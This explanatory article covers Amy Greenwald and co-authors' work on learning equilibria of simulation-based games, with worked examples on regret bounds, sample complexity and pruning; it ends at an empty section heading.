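# Amy Greenwald's work on learning games from simulation data

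## What a simulation-based game is and how to set one up

Amy Greenwald, a computer scientist and professor at Brown University, studies software agents that bid, trade and compete with one another. She aims to build agents that interact effectively with others, and to explain and predict what happens when such agents meet (Brown CS, *Amy Greenwald*). In 2026, an international foundation for research on multiagent systems honoured two of her older papers, one with Keith Hall and one with Amir Jafari, for their lasting influence on learning in games (Brown CS, *Amy Greenwald Receives An IFAAMAS Influential Paper Award*, 2026).

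Some of Greenwald's later work studies strategic situations that nobody can write down as equations but that a computer can simulate. For example, a simulator can run one day of an advertising market and report each bidder's profit, but the profits change from run to run because different customers turn up. Greenwald and her co-authors worked out how many runs analysts need before they can trust what the data imply about strategic behaviour, and how to make do with fewer runs. She worked most often with Enrique Areyan Viqueira and Cyrus Cousins, and Eli Upfal and Bhaskar Mishra joined them on some of the papers. Cousins writes on a project page titled *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that the group went on from estimating the properties of a given game to choosing a game's rules.

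### The basic terms

A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and utilities. A strategy profile is one choice of strategy for every player. A player's utility at a profile measures how well that player does, averaged over chance. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the field (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024), uses the textbook case of two friends who each pick a concert without consulting the other. Both would rather go together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In each cell of the game's table, the first number is the row player's utility and the second is the column player's.

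| | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Regret is the most a player could gain by switching strategy while all the others keep theirs:

regret of player *i* at *s* = max over *s′ᵢ* of *uᵢ*(*s′ᵢ*, *s₋ᵢ*) − *uᵢ*(*s*)

where *s₋ᵢ* stands for the strategies of everyone except *i*. If Row goes to Bach and Column to Stravinsky, both get 0, and either could get 2 by joining the other, so each has a regret of 2. At a Nash equilibrium every player's regret is zero. Both friends at Bach is one such profile, and both at Stravinsky is another.

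These are equilibria in pure strategies, meaning single definite choices. A mixed strategy picks among the choices at random with set probabilities, and the concert game has one equilibrium of this kind as well. Row chooses Bach with probability 3/5 and Column chooses Bach with probability 2/5. Each then expects 1.2 from either concert and has no reason to change. (The survey prints 2/3 and 1/3 for this point, which does not fit its own payoffs.)

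An ε-Nash equilibrium relaxes this condition by allowing each player a regret of up to ε. Suppose both friends toss a fair coin to choose a concert. Each expects a payoff of 1.25 and could raise it to 1.5 by always going to the preferred concert if the other kept tossing, so the coin tosses form a 0.25-Nash equilibrium. This looser notion suits the work described here because estimates from a simulator always carry some error.

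### From simulator to empirical game

In a simulation-based game the analyst knows the players and their strategies but not the utilities. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, gather everything that chance decides in a run into one object, a condition *x*. It may hold the bidders' private values, the fall of the dice or the weather. Once *x* is fixed, a profile *s* settles every player's utility, written *u*(*s*; *x*). The true utility of the profile is the average of *u*(*s*; *x*) over the probability distribution from which the conditions come. The analyst needs no formula for *u* or for that distribution, only a program that draws a condition, plays out the profile and reports the result. One such run is a query. With *m* queries at the same profile, the estimate is the plain average:

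*û*(*s*) = (1/*m*) × [*u*(*s*; *x₁*) + … + *u*(*s*; *xₘ*)]

The table of these averages, with an entry for each player at each profile, is the empirical game. Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) means building such a table and analysing it with the ordinary tools of game theory.

Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald give the example of an auction in which three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another. Bids are sealed, and the highest bidder pays the amount of the bid. A complete strategy would name a bid for every possible set of private values and every possible history of earlier sales, which are too many to list. The survey therefore restricts the bidders to a simple rule. Before each sale, a bidder calculates how much the next good would add to the value of the goods already won, ignoring later sales, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount. The fraction may be 0.3, 0.5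 or 0.7, which gives three strategies. The random condition is the draw of the bidders' values. The bidders are interchangeable, so only the number using each fraction matters, which reduces the 27 profiles to ten distinct ones. After 10,000 runs of each profile, one bidder's average utility was as follows.

| The other two bid | Own fraction 0.3 | Own fraction 0.5 | Own fraction 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
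| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

If all three bid 0.3, each earns 51.5. A bidder who switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9, so all three bidding 0.3 is a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game. It is the only one in pure strategies. When the other two bid 0.5, a bidder earns 36.8 by also bidding 0.5 and 36.9 by switching to 0.3. All three bidding 0.5 therefore misses being an equilibrium by only 0.1, a difference that a little sampling error could create or erase.

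Tables like this grow fast, because *n* players with *k* strategies each have *kⁿ* profiles. If the players are interchangeable, the number falls to the binomial coefficient C(*n* + *k* − 1, *n*). Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, give the example of six players and three strategies, where 729 cells shrink to 28. Even so, the list of strategies has to be short, because simulations can be slow. One supply-chain game that the survey discusses took seven hours of processor time per run.

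### Whole programs as strategies

Analysts keep the list of strategies short by letting each one stand for a complete way of playing, and the result is called a meta-game. Tuyls and colleagues suggest that the strategies in a meta-game of poker might be "aggressive", "tight" and "passive", whereas the full game would need a decision for every hand and every bet. The simulator still plays all the hands, but the payoff table is small because it covers only these few strategies.

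The entries can also be finished programs. In *Rock, Paper, StarCraft*, Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues (2021) took a set of bots from a 2015 tournament of StarCraft, a real-time war game, and treated the choice of bot as a game in itself. They found that a player who kept to the Nash equilibrium did less well than one who departed from it to exploit opponents that chose their bots badly. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to switch, but an equilibrium strategy may not be the best reply to an opponent who errs.

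Tuyls and colleagues did the same with successive versions of AlphaGo, the Go program, and found that adding an unrelated program to the list could produce a cycle in which no entry is the strongest. A chess example in the survey uses 56 snapshots of AlphaZero, saved at different points in its training, with win rates as utilities. In a ranking by a method modelled on evolution, the snapshot from 86.4 per cent of the way through training came fifth, above several that had trained for longer.

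Most EGTA to date uses meta-game tables, which don't record the order of moves or what each player knew when moving. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) continues a line of research that represents the empirical game as a tree, which keeps some of this information and allows stricter notions of equilibrium.

### Origins in trading agents

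The method grew out of research on automated trade. In 1999, the year she received her doctorate from New York University, Greenwald was at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, where a group was modelling an economy of software agents. *Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) combined an economic model of programs that search the internet for prices with simulations of programs that set them. *Strategic Pricebot Dynamics* (Greenwald, Kephart and Tesauro) compared four pricing algorithms. One of them, the "derivative follower", keeps moving its price in whichever direction last raised profit. When every seller used the same algorithm, derivative followers earned more than either sellers that computed a game-theoretic price or sellers that made the best short-term reply to their rivals. However, a single derivative follower could gain by switching to one of those two algorithms.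 In the terms above, each strategy is a whole program, and the profile in which every seller is a derivative follower has positive regret.

Wellman and colleagues trace the idea of an empirical game over a restricted set of strategies to work by Olivier Armantier and co-authors in 2000. They trace the first explicit game model estimated by simulation to William Walsh's 2001 dissertation. Walsh then joined the IBM group, whose members were the first to argue openly for equilibrium analysis of such models, in a 2002 paper. Over the next two decades, researchers at the University of Michigan, where Wellman works, developed the method under the name EGTA.

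Much of their material came from the Trading Agent Competition, a series of tournaments in simulated markets. Separate teams wrote the programs, so nobody knew in advance how they would affect one another, but researchers could find out afterwards by building an empirical game. One such analysis helped to explain the ruinous price cutting in the 2003 supply-chain tournament. *The First International Trading Agent Competition*, by Peter Stone and Greenwald, describes 12 of the 22 programs entered in July 2000, and the two published a book on the competition with Wellman in 2007. Greenwald also competed, and her program won the travel division in 2006 "in a photo finish", according to *RoxyBot-06* (Greenwald, Lee and Naroditskiy, 2014).

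The 2024 survey, revised in 2025, brings this work together and divides EGTA into subproblems, because progress on one of them is easier to judge than progress on a whole framework. An inner loop runs the simulator on a fixed list of strategies, estimates the utilities, analyses the resulting table, and selects which profiles to run next. An outer loop changes the list of strategies. Separate chapters cover incomplete tables, statistical error, and the design of market rules.

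One subproblem, called game model learning in the survey, is to predict utilities for profiles that nobody has simulated. Suppose we add a fourth fraction, 0.4, to the auction. Interpolating halfway between the known values for 0.3 and 0.5 predicts that a bidder at 0.4 facing two at 0.3 earns 47.85, but the simulator gave 50.48. Interpolation would therefore have made the loss from switching from 0.3 to 0.4 look more than three times as large as it is. Greenwald's own results with Areyan Viqueira and Cousins mainly address the statistical subproblems and take the list of strategies as given.

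### Choosing and extending the list

The choice of strategies to list is the first thing that can go wrong. The equilibrium of the auction table is an equilibrium only among the fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It remains one when 0.4 is added, since 50.48 is less than 51.5. But it is at the lower end of the list, so the obvious next candidate is a fraction below 0.3, and more simulation of the three listed strategies would not show whether the equilibrium holds against it. The pricing study shows how much one strategy can matter, since its fourth algorithm, which learned to allow for the long-term effects of its prices, outperformed the other three.

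For any fixed profile, adding strategies to the list can only raise regret or leave it unchanged, because each new strategy is one more way to deviate. Wellman and colleagues use a small game to show that the solutions need not get steadily better when the analyst solves the game again after each addition. In this game, two players share four strategies, and the table gives the row player's utility (the column player's is the mirror image).

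| Own strategy | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

With only strategy 1 on the list, both players play 1 in the solution. Its regret in the full game is 3, because a player who switched to strategy 4 would get a payoff of 4 instead of 1. Once strategy 2 is added, both play 2 and the regret is 4. Adding strategy 3 raises the regret to 5, and it falls to 0 only when strategy 4 is added.

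In the double oracle method, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues published in 2003, the analyst finds a Nash equilibrium of the listed strategies, searches the whole strategy space for each player's best response to it, adds those responses to the list and repeats. If the best responses are already on the list, the equilibrium holds in the full game and the search can stop. In the four-strategy game, one addition is enough, because the best response to strategy 1 is strategy 4, and both players settle on 4 once it is on the list.

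Real strategy spaces are too large to search exactly. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, trains a neural network by trial and error to play well against the current target, then adds the trained network to the list of strategies. The analyst can choose the target, which may be the Nash equilibrium (as in double oracle), an even mixture of all the strategies found so far, or just the latest strategy (which amounts to self-play). Lanctot and colleagues argued that training only against the equilibrium produces specialists that do poorly against other plausible opponents, so one of their alternatives gives every strategy on the list at least a small probability of appearing in training.

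According to the survey, it is still unknown which target works best for a given game. In one simple auction game, even adding random strategies to the list sped up the search considerably compared with using best responses to equilibrium alone. Targeting the mixture of listed strategies with the lowest regret in the full game rules out backward steps, but finding that mixture takes a lot of computation, and in experiments it did not always beat the alternatives. Some published comparisons are also hard to interpret because researchers used one solution method to evaluate the lists from double oracle and another to evaluate those from its rivals, so the results reflect differences in both the lists and the evaluation methods.

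Training adds further uncertainty, because a network may miss a profitable deviation even if one exists. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that theory offers no strong link between the equilibria of a restricted list of strategies and those of the full game, except in the limit, and that confidence in extending results from one to the other generally rests on experiments.

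## How many simulation runs make an equilibrium trustworthy

Even when the list of strategies is right, each entry in the table has some random error because it averages a finite number of runs. In the auction table, all three bidding 0.5 just missed being an equilibrium, with a utility of 36.8 for staying and 36.9 for switching to 0.3. If the true averages are 36.86 and 36.85, then all three bidding 0.5 is a Nash equilibrium of the true game, and errors of at most 0.06 removed it from the table. Errors in the other direction could just as easily create an equilibrium that the true game lacks. More runs shrink the errors, but the remaining error can still reverse the order of two utilities that are close enough.

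Regret is much steadier. At this profile it is 0.1 in the table and 0 in the true game, so the small errors changed it only slightly. Greenwald and her co-authors therefore state their guarantees in terms of regret.

### The central theorem

An estimated game is a uniform ε-approximation of the true game if every utility of every player is within ε of its true value. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues proved that in this case:

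- every Nash equilibrium of the true game is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the estimated game;
- every 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the estimated game is a 4ε-Nash equilibrium of the true game.

The proof rests on the fact that regret is a difference between two utilities, one after the best switch and one before it. At worst, the estimate after the switch is ε too high and the estimate before it is ε too low, which makes the estimated regret 2ε larger than the true regret. If *s′* is the profile after player *i*'s best switch according to the estimates, then

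estimated regret = *û*ᵢ(*s′*) − *û*ᵢ(*s*) ≤ (*u*ᵢ(*s′*) + ε) − (*u*ᵢ(*s*) − ε) ≤ true regret + 2ε

At a true equilibrium, the true regret is zero, so the estimated regret is at most 2ε. The same argument with the two games swapped shows that true regret exceeds estimated regret by at most 2ε, so a profile with an estimated regret of 2ε has a true regret of at most 4ε. These bounds also hold for mixed strategies, because their utilities are weighted averages of entries in the table, and a weighted average of errors cannot exceed the largest error.

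The analyst lists every profile whose estimated regret is at most 2ε. This list contains all the true equilibria, a property the group calls perfect recall. It may also contain false ones, but no player at any of them could gain more than 4ε by switching, which the group calls approximate precision. Listing only the exact equilibria of the estimated game could miss true ones. In the auction, where ε = 0.06, the analyst keeps every profile with an estimated regret of up to 0.12. These include the profile in which all three players bid 0.5, which a search for exact equilibria would have dropped.

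The theorem guarantees only that bidders in a listed profile would gain little by switching, so the profile may not resemble a true equilibrium. For example, the profile in which everyone bids 0.5 can be on the list even if the only true equilibrium has everyone bidding 0.3.

Parts of this result were already known. Areyan Viqueira, Greenwald and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Simulation-Based Games from Data*, a short summary of the work, name two predecessors. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik had analysed in 2010 how the equilibria of an empirical game behave as the number of runs grows. The Brown group describes his results as holding in the limit, though his paper also has a bound for finite samples. Tuyls and colleagues proved in 2018 that a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the true one, and calculated how many runs this takes. (The Brown papers credit them with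 recall, but the lemma as printed goes from the estimated game to the true one.)

The mathematical step from there is short, since the same proof works in both directions. The Brown group combined the two directions into a statement about the whole set of equilibria. They also removed the independence assumption used to calculate the number of runs.

### Getting every estimate right at once

The theorem applies only when every entry in the table is accurate. A single bad entry can hide a true equilibrium, or make a profitable switch look worthless, so that a bad profile appears stable. Suppose each estimate has a 5 per cent chance of missing its target accuracy. A game with two players and three strategies each has 18 utilities, and if the misses are independent, the chance that all 18 estimates are good is about 40 per cent. With ten strategies each, there are 200 utilities, and on average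 ten of the estimates will miss.

The standard remedy has two steps. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits the chance that a single average is far off. If a utility always falls within a range of width *c*, the average of *m* independent runs misses the true value by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2*m*ε²/*c*²). The union bound then covers the whole table: the chance that at least one of *N* estimates fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. Setting this sum equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for *m* gives the number of runs per profile:

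*m* ≥ *c*² ln(2*N*/δ) / (2ε²)

In global sampling, which follows from this formula, the analyst runs every profile *m* times, averages the results, and reports the table together with its ε. If the budget fixes *m*, the formula gives the achievable ε. Wellman and colleagues credit Tuyls and colleagues with being the first to try this procedure.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a known range for the utilities and independent runs at any given profile. The union bound does not require utilities to be independent across players or profiles. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues give the example of a game in which everyone does well on snowy days and badly on rainy ones. The utilities then rise and fall together, but the bound still holds as long as the weather is drawn independently for each run.

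Tuyls and colleagues had assumed that the estimates were independent of one another, which saves very little. For 18 utilities with *c* = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, their probability bound requires 1,312 runs per profile, and the union bound requires 1,316. (The formula they print for the number of runs leaves out a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, and would give 1,173.)

The next table uses the same values of *c*, ε and δ. Each run gives the utilities of all players, so the total number of runs is the number of profiles times the runs per profile.

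| Game | Profiles | Utilities (*N*) | Runs per profile | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 3 strategies each | 9 | 18 | 1,316 | 11,844 |
| 2 players, 10 strategies each | 100 | 200 | 1,798 | 179,800 |
| 5 players, 10 strategies each | 100,000 | 500,000 | 3,363 | 336,300,000 |

From the smallest game to the largest, the number of utilities grows almost 28,000-fold, but the runs per profile grow only about 2.6-fold because *N* appears inside a logarithm. The largest game needs so many runs because it has 100,000 profiles. At seven hours per run, as in the supply-chain game mentioned earlier, the smallest game would take more than nine years of processor time and the largest about 270,000 years.

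Cutting the number of profiles therefore lowers the total number of runs far more than relaxing δ does. If the five players are interchangeable, the 100,000 profiles reduce to 2,002 and the 500,000 utilities to 7,150. The formula then gives 2,513 runs per profile, or about 5 million in total instead of 336 million. In the smallest game, lowering the failure probability from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000 raises the runs per profile only from 1,316 to 2,237, whereas improving accuracy by halving ε quadruples them.

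The range matters as much as ε, because only their ratio enters the formula. Tuyls and colleagues analysed a small poker game in which each player had three strategies, with 100 runs per profile and outcomes from −13 to 13. With *c* = 26 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives an ε of about 4.7, so the analyst would have to keep every profile with a regret of up to 9.4. But all the utilities in the estimated table lie between −6.10 and 1.06, so no regret can exceed 7.16 and the guarantee rules out no profiles. Reducing ε to 0.5 would take 8,896 runs per profile.

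The near-tie in the auction is even harder to resolve. Determining whether 36.8 or 36.9 is truly larger requires an ε of 0.05. Even if a bidder's utility never exceeded 51.5, the average in the table when everyone bids 0.3, the formula would require about 3.5 million runs of each profile, compared with the 10,000 the survey used.

In some applications, simulation runs take little compute but data are scarce. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, distinguish the number of simulator queries from the number of random conditions drawn. In an auction, learning what real bidders would pay may require market research, but the analyst can reuse each set of values at every strategy profile. The largest game in the table needs 336 million queries but only 3,363 sets of values. The number of sets needed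 grows only with the logarithm of the size of the game. In a game such as StarCraft, however, running the simulator is the main burden.

Some analysts instead use bootstrapping, which means resampling the existing runs to see how much the results vary. According to Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, this usually gives tighter error estimates, but the estimates can be too optimistic when the distribution is skewed or has rare extreme values. Bootstrapping also has no guarantee for a finite number of runs.

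### The Rademacher alternative

The union bound adds up the probabilities of failure for all the estimates as if no two ever failed together. If many utilities depend on the same weather, their errors largely coincide, and the sum overstates the chance that at least one estimate fails. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues therefore offer a second bound, based on Rademacher averages, that considers all the utilities in the table together.

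The analyst tosses a fair coin for each sampled condition and gives that condition a sign, +1 or −1. For every utility, the analyst then averages the sampled values with these signs attached. The signs are random, so each average should be close to zero, and the largest of them in absolute value, *R*, measures how far chance can push some entry in the table. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within

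2*R* + 3*c*√(ln(1/δ)/(2*m*))

of its true value. The number of utilities does not appear in this expression. Utilities that move together count almost as one, and the analyst need not know in advance that they do.

The bound's disadvantage is the factor of 3 in its second term. Even if *R* were zero, the bound could be tighter than Hoeffding's only when *N* exceeds 1/(2δ⁸). At δ = 0.1 the threshold is 50 million utilities, as in a game with two players and 5,000 strategies each. At δ = 0.05 it is 12.8 billion. The five-player game above has half a million utilities, far too few at either level. For the short lists of strategies that most analysts use, the union bound is better.

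### Tests of global sampling

The group's first test used a congestion game, in which players choose among shared facilities and do worse as a facility gets more crowded. The game had 32 profiles and a single pure equilibrium. The list of equilibria from global sampling included the true one in all 200 trials at each of four sample sizes, and the number of false equilibria fell as the number of runs rose.

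The 2019 paper also tested how loose the bounds are by shrinking the reported ε and counting how often the theorem's two statements still held for pure equilibria. In two sets of 200 small random games, they held nearly every time except when the group halved ε and set δ below 0.15. The number of runs grows with 1/ε², so if the reported error is even one and a half times too large, the bound requires more than twice as many runs as necessary.

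Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald ran a broader test in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2020). They used GAMUT, a program that generates random games of many standard types, to draw 60 games from each of ten classes of two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, congestion games and zero-sum games. They scaled the utilities to lie between −10 and 10 and added random noise to imitate a simulator. They then estimated each game ten times at each of five sample sizes, from 10 to 160 runs per profile. They computed the equilibria of the noise-free games with Gambit, a program that solves games, and measured the largest regret of these equilibria in the estimated games. By the theorem, this regret should be at most 2ε with probability 95 per cent. Its average was below 2ε in every class and at every noise level.

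This test was easy to pass. The widest noise ranged from −2.5 to 2.5, so the average of 160 runs is typically off by about 0.11. For a game with two strategies per player and *c* = 25 (the range of utilities plus noise), Hoeffding's bound gives an ε of about 3.4 and allows a regret of 6.7. The bound is so loose because it uses only the range, so it has to hold for the worst noise possible within that range. Bounds based on the measured noise are much tighter, and the same paper introduced one. The test also covered only the first half of the theorem, that true equilibria are still approximate equilibria in the estimated game, and the paper reported average regrets instead of how often the guarantee failed.

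How small ε should be depends on the game. Cousins and colleagues generated 100 games from each of eight GAMUT classes, with 300 to 350 profiles per game, and counted the pure ε-Nash equilibria at different values of ε. In random zero-sum games the false equilibria disappeared steadily as ε fell, so every improvement in accuracy was useful. In two other classes they disappeared all at once at a threshold, and improving accuracy past that point had no further effect. The analyst usually does not know in advance which kind of game the simulator represents.

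### Beyond equilibria

The proof of the theorem uses only one fact about regret, that changing every utility by at most ε changes regret by at most 2ε. In 2022 the group extended the result to every λ-Lipschitz property of a game, meaning any property that changes by at most λε when every utility changes by at most ε. Regret is 2-Lipschitz because it is a difference between two utilities. Taking the largest or smallest of several quantities does not raise λ, so the analyst can work out λ from how a property is built.

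A strategy's worst-case value, the least it can earn whatever the other players do, is 1-Lipschitz, so its error is never larger than the largest error in the utilities. In the auction table, the worst case for every fraction is two rivals bidding 0.7, against whom a bidder earns 28.0 at 0.3, 29.9 at 0.5 and 22.0 at 0.7. A cautious bidder would choose 0.5, even though the equilibrium is at 0.3. If every utility is within 0.9 of its true value, so are these three numbers, and 0.5 remains the safest.

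Welfare measures combine the utilities of all players into one number. The average utility, the utility of the worst-off player, and Gini welfare, which gives worse-off players at least as much weight as better-off ones, are all 1-Lipschitz. For a measure with Lipschitz constant λ, the estimated maximum welfare is within λε of the true maximum, and the profile with the highest estimated welfare has a true welfare within 2λε of that maximum.

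The extension fails for part of another family, the power means. With weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1 and utilities that are not negative, the power mean is

(*w*₁*u*₁^ρ + … + *wₙuₙ*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When the power ρ is 1, the measure is the weighted average of the players' utilities, and as ρ becomes more negative, it approaches the utility of the worst-off player. The measure is 1-Lipschitz for ρ ≥ 1. It is also Lipschitz for negative ρ, but the constant grows quickly as ρ approaches zero. With three equally weighted players, the constant is 3 at ρ = −1 and 59,049 at ρ = −0.1. For 0 ≤ ρ < 1, the measure is not Lipschitz.

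The excluded range includes Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the utilities, which is the limit of the power mean at ρ = 0. If two players have utilities of 0 and 1, their Nash welfare is 0. If the first utility is estimated as 0.0001, the estimated Nash welfare is 0.01, an error a hundred times as large. Cousins and colleagues found the same pattern when they randomly changed the utilities in a congestion game by up to 0.02. The error in the power mean stayed within 0.02 for powers above 1 but could become very large for powers near 0. Estimates of Nash welfare still approach the true value as runs accumulate, though perhaps slowly.

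This improvement is not guaranteed for the price of anarchy, which compares the best achievable welfare with the welfare at the worst equilibrium. The price of anarchy depends on which profiles are equilibria, and small errors can change that. In the auction, the bidders' utilities add up to 154.5 when all bid 0.3 and to about 110 when all bid 0.5. If the second profile is an equilibrium by a margin of 0.01, an error slightly larger than that can remove it and raise the welfare of the worst pure equilibrium by about 44.

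## How to use fewer runs without losing the guarantee

Hoeffding's bound allows for the noisiest case within a utility's range, where half the runs land at each end and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is *c*²/4. Many simulators are far less noisy, so most of the runs that guard against this case are wasted. Greenwald and her co-authors save runs by measuring the noise and by dropping profiles that need no further simulation.

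### Bounds that use the variance

In 1962 George Bennett published an inequality that takes the variance into account. In the simplified form that Cousins and colleagues give, if no utility has a variance above *v*, then with probability 1 − δ all *N* estimates are within ε after

*m* = 2 ln(2*N*/δ) × (*c*/(3ε) + *v*/ε²)

runs per profile. The term *v*/ε² is the cost of ordinary noise, and with *v* = *c*²/4 it gives Hoeffding's number by itself. The term *c*/(3ε) covers rare extreme outcomes, which can be large even when the variance is small.

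Suppose two players have ten strategies each, so that *N* = 200, and let *c* = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. Suppose also that the variance is 0.01, so a run typically differs from the mean by about a tenth of the range. The logarithm is 8.99 and the two terms in the bracket are 6.67 and 4, so 192 runs per profile are enough, compared with 1,798 under Hoeffding's bound. At ε = 0.01, 2,397 runs are enough, compared with 44,936 under Hoeffding's bound. The ratio of Hoeffding's number to the smaller one rises towards 25 as ε shrinks, because the largest possible variance is 25 times the actual one.

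The analyst rarely knows the variance and has to estimate it from the same runs:

*v̂* = [(*u*(*s*; *x₁*) − *û*(*s*))² + … + (*u*(*s*; *xₘ*) − *û*(*s*))²] / (*m* − 1)

The observed variance can be too low by chance, for instance when a rare heavy loss has not come up yet. Cousins and colleagues therefore add a safety margin, derived from another inequality, and put the sum into Bennett's bound. In the example, an observed variance of 0.01 requires 470 runs. With that many runs, the margin raises the variance used in the calculation to 0.047, almost five times the observed figure, but the number of runs is still about a quarter of what Hoeffding's bound requires. If the noise is close to its maximum, the new bound is slightly worse than Hoeffding's, so the algorithm computes both and uses the smaller.

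Areyan Viqueira and colleagues introduced an earlier version in 2020, which applied the largest observed variance to every utility. In all ten classes of GAMUT games they tested, it gave a smaller ε than Hoeffding's bound for the same number of runs. For a game with two strategies per player and the widest noise they used, Hoeffding's ε is 3.4 at 160 runs per profile, while the 2022 formula gives about 2.0. At 5,120 runs, the figures are 0.59 and 0.11.

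### Sampling in batches

Variance usually differs from profile to profile, and global sampling runs the quiet profiles as often as the noisy ones. Progressive sampling with pruning avoids this. In the 2022 version, the analyst sets ε and δ and then proceeds in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of random conditions and run the simulator on them at every profile that still has an unfinished utility.
2. Update the average and the observed variance of each unfinished utility, and compute its own error bound.
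3. Drop every utility whose error bound is at most ε.
4. If any utilities remain, draw another batch, large enough to multiply the total so far by a fixed factor, and repeat.

Each round adds another chance of a misleading estimate, so the analyst has to divide δ among the rounds. Small batches mean more rounds and looser bounds, while large batches spend extra runs on utilities that could already have been dropped. With a growth factor of 1.1, the example above needs up to 29 rounds. The analyst can then drop a utility with an observed variance of 0.01 after about 650 runs instead of 470, and one with the maximum variance after about 2,700.

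Suppose that 90 of the 100 profiles are quiet in this sense and ten have the maximum noise. Progressive sampling makes about 85,500 queries, and global sampling with Hoeffding's bound makes 179,800. But progressive sampling needs 2,700 random conditions for the noisy profiles, while global sampling needs 1,798. If each condition requires market research and each query takes little compute, global sampling is the better choice.

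Cousins and colleagues found the same trade-off in congestion games with three players and 343 profiles. Their algorithm made fewer queries than global sampling, even when they gave global sampling the true maximum variance, but it needed more random conditions than global sampling with Hoeffding's bound.

The savings from pruning depend on how the variances are spread. The group ran the algorithm on four zero-sum games with 80 strategies per player, which differed in how they drew the noise levels. Pruning greatly reduced the number of queries when most levels were far below the maximum, but made little difference when most were close to it. If all the variances are equal, the algorithm can't drop anything until near the end, and it does worse than global sampling on both counts.

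There is not much left to gain by this route. Any method that estimates every utility to within ε must, in the worst case, make about

(ln(*N*/δ)/ε²) × (the sum, over all profiles, of the largest variance at each)

queries, even if it knows the variances in advance. The 2022 algorithm matches this apart from constant factors, a very slowly growing term for the number of rounds, and a term in *c*/ε that matters less as ε shrinks. To do much better, an analyst has to leave some utilities poorly estimated, which is possible when only the equilibria are of interest.

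### Dropping what cannot be an equilibrium

The 2020 algorithm did this in two ways. In a search for pure equilibria, it dropped a player's utility at a profile once that player's estimated regret there exceeded twice the current error bound. The true regret must then be positive, so the profile is not an equilibrium. It is also not the player's best alternative to any other profile, so the player's exact utility there seems not to matter. In the auction table, a bidder has a regret of 7.9 when all three bid 0.7, so the algorithm could drop that entry once the error bound fell below 3.95. The profile in which all bid 0.5 has a regret of 0.1 and would stay until the bound fell below 0.05.

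When the analyst wants mixed equilibria, high regret is not enough to rule out a profile, because a mixed strategy can involve profiles that are poor choices on their own. In this case the algorithm dropped only dominated strategies, which are worse than some other single strategy whatever the other players do. In the auction, a fraction of 0.7 earns at least 6.0 less than a fraction of 0.3 whatever the two rivals do, so the algorithm can drop every profile containing 0.7 once the error bound is below 3. After 0.7 is dropped, 0.3 also earns more than 0.5 in every remaining case, but in one case by only 0.1.

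Areyan Viqueira and colleagues compared the dominance rule with global sampling. They calculated how many runs global sampling needs for an ε of 0.125 under Hoeffding's bound. The pruning algorithm then went through four rounds, with a quarter, a half, one and two times that number of runs. These are the average total runs for two-player congestion games, with Hoeffding's bound used for both methods.

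| Facilities | Utilities | Global sampling | Progressive sampling with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 170,000 | 370,000 |
| 3 | 98 | 1.14 million | 1.45 million |
| 4 | 450 | 6.22 million | 4.92 million |
| 5 | 1,922 | 30.5 million | 16.5 million |

(The paper labels its counts as tens of thousands. Hoeffding's formula with the test's own settings gives totals ten times as large for global sampling, so the label is probably wrong, but the ratios are unaffected.)

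Pruning used more than twice as many samples as global sampling in the smallest games, but just over half as many in the largest. The comparison understates pruning's benefit, because its last round also brought the error down to about 0.08 in the largest games. Global sampling would need roughly 75 million samples to reach that error, four to five times as many as pruning used.

According to the paper, pruning also needs "exponentially fewer" samples in large enough games, which in its experiments means two players with ten or more strategies each. The sample counts don't support this. In zero-sum games with ten strategies per player, pruning took more samples than global sampling, 2.68 million against 2.54 million. Pruning's advantage grows with the size of the game, but the experiments covered four sizes and the saving at the largest was about half, which isn't evidence of an exponential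 gap.

In some games, pruning saved nothing. In Grab the Dollar, two players each choose when to grab a dollar. Whoever grabs first gets a high utility and the other gets a middling one, but if they grab at the same time, the dollar rips and both get a low one. A player who grabs first earns the same no matter how early, so many neighbouring profiles have identical utilities. Few strategies are dominated by a clear margin, so the algorithm can prune almost nothing.

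### The error in the 2020 guarantee

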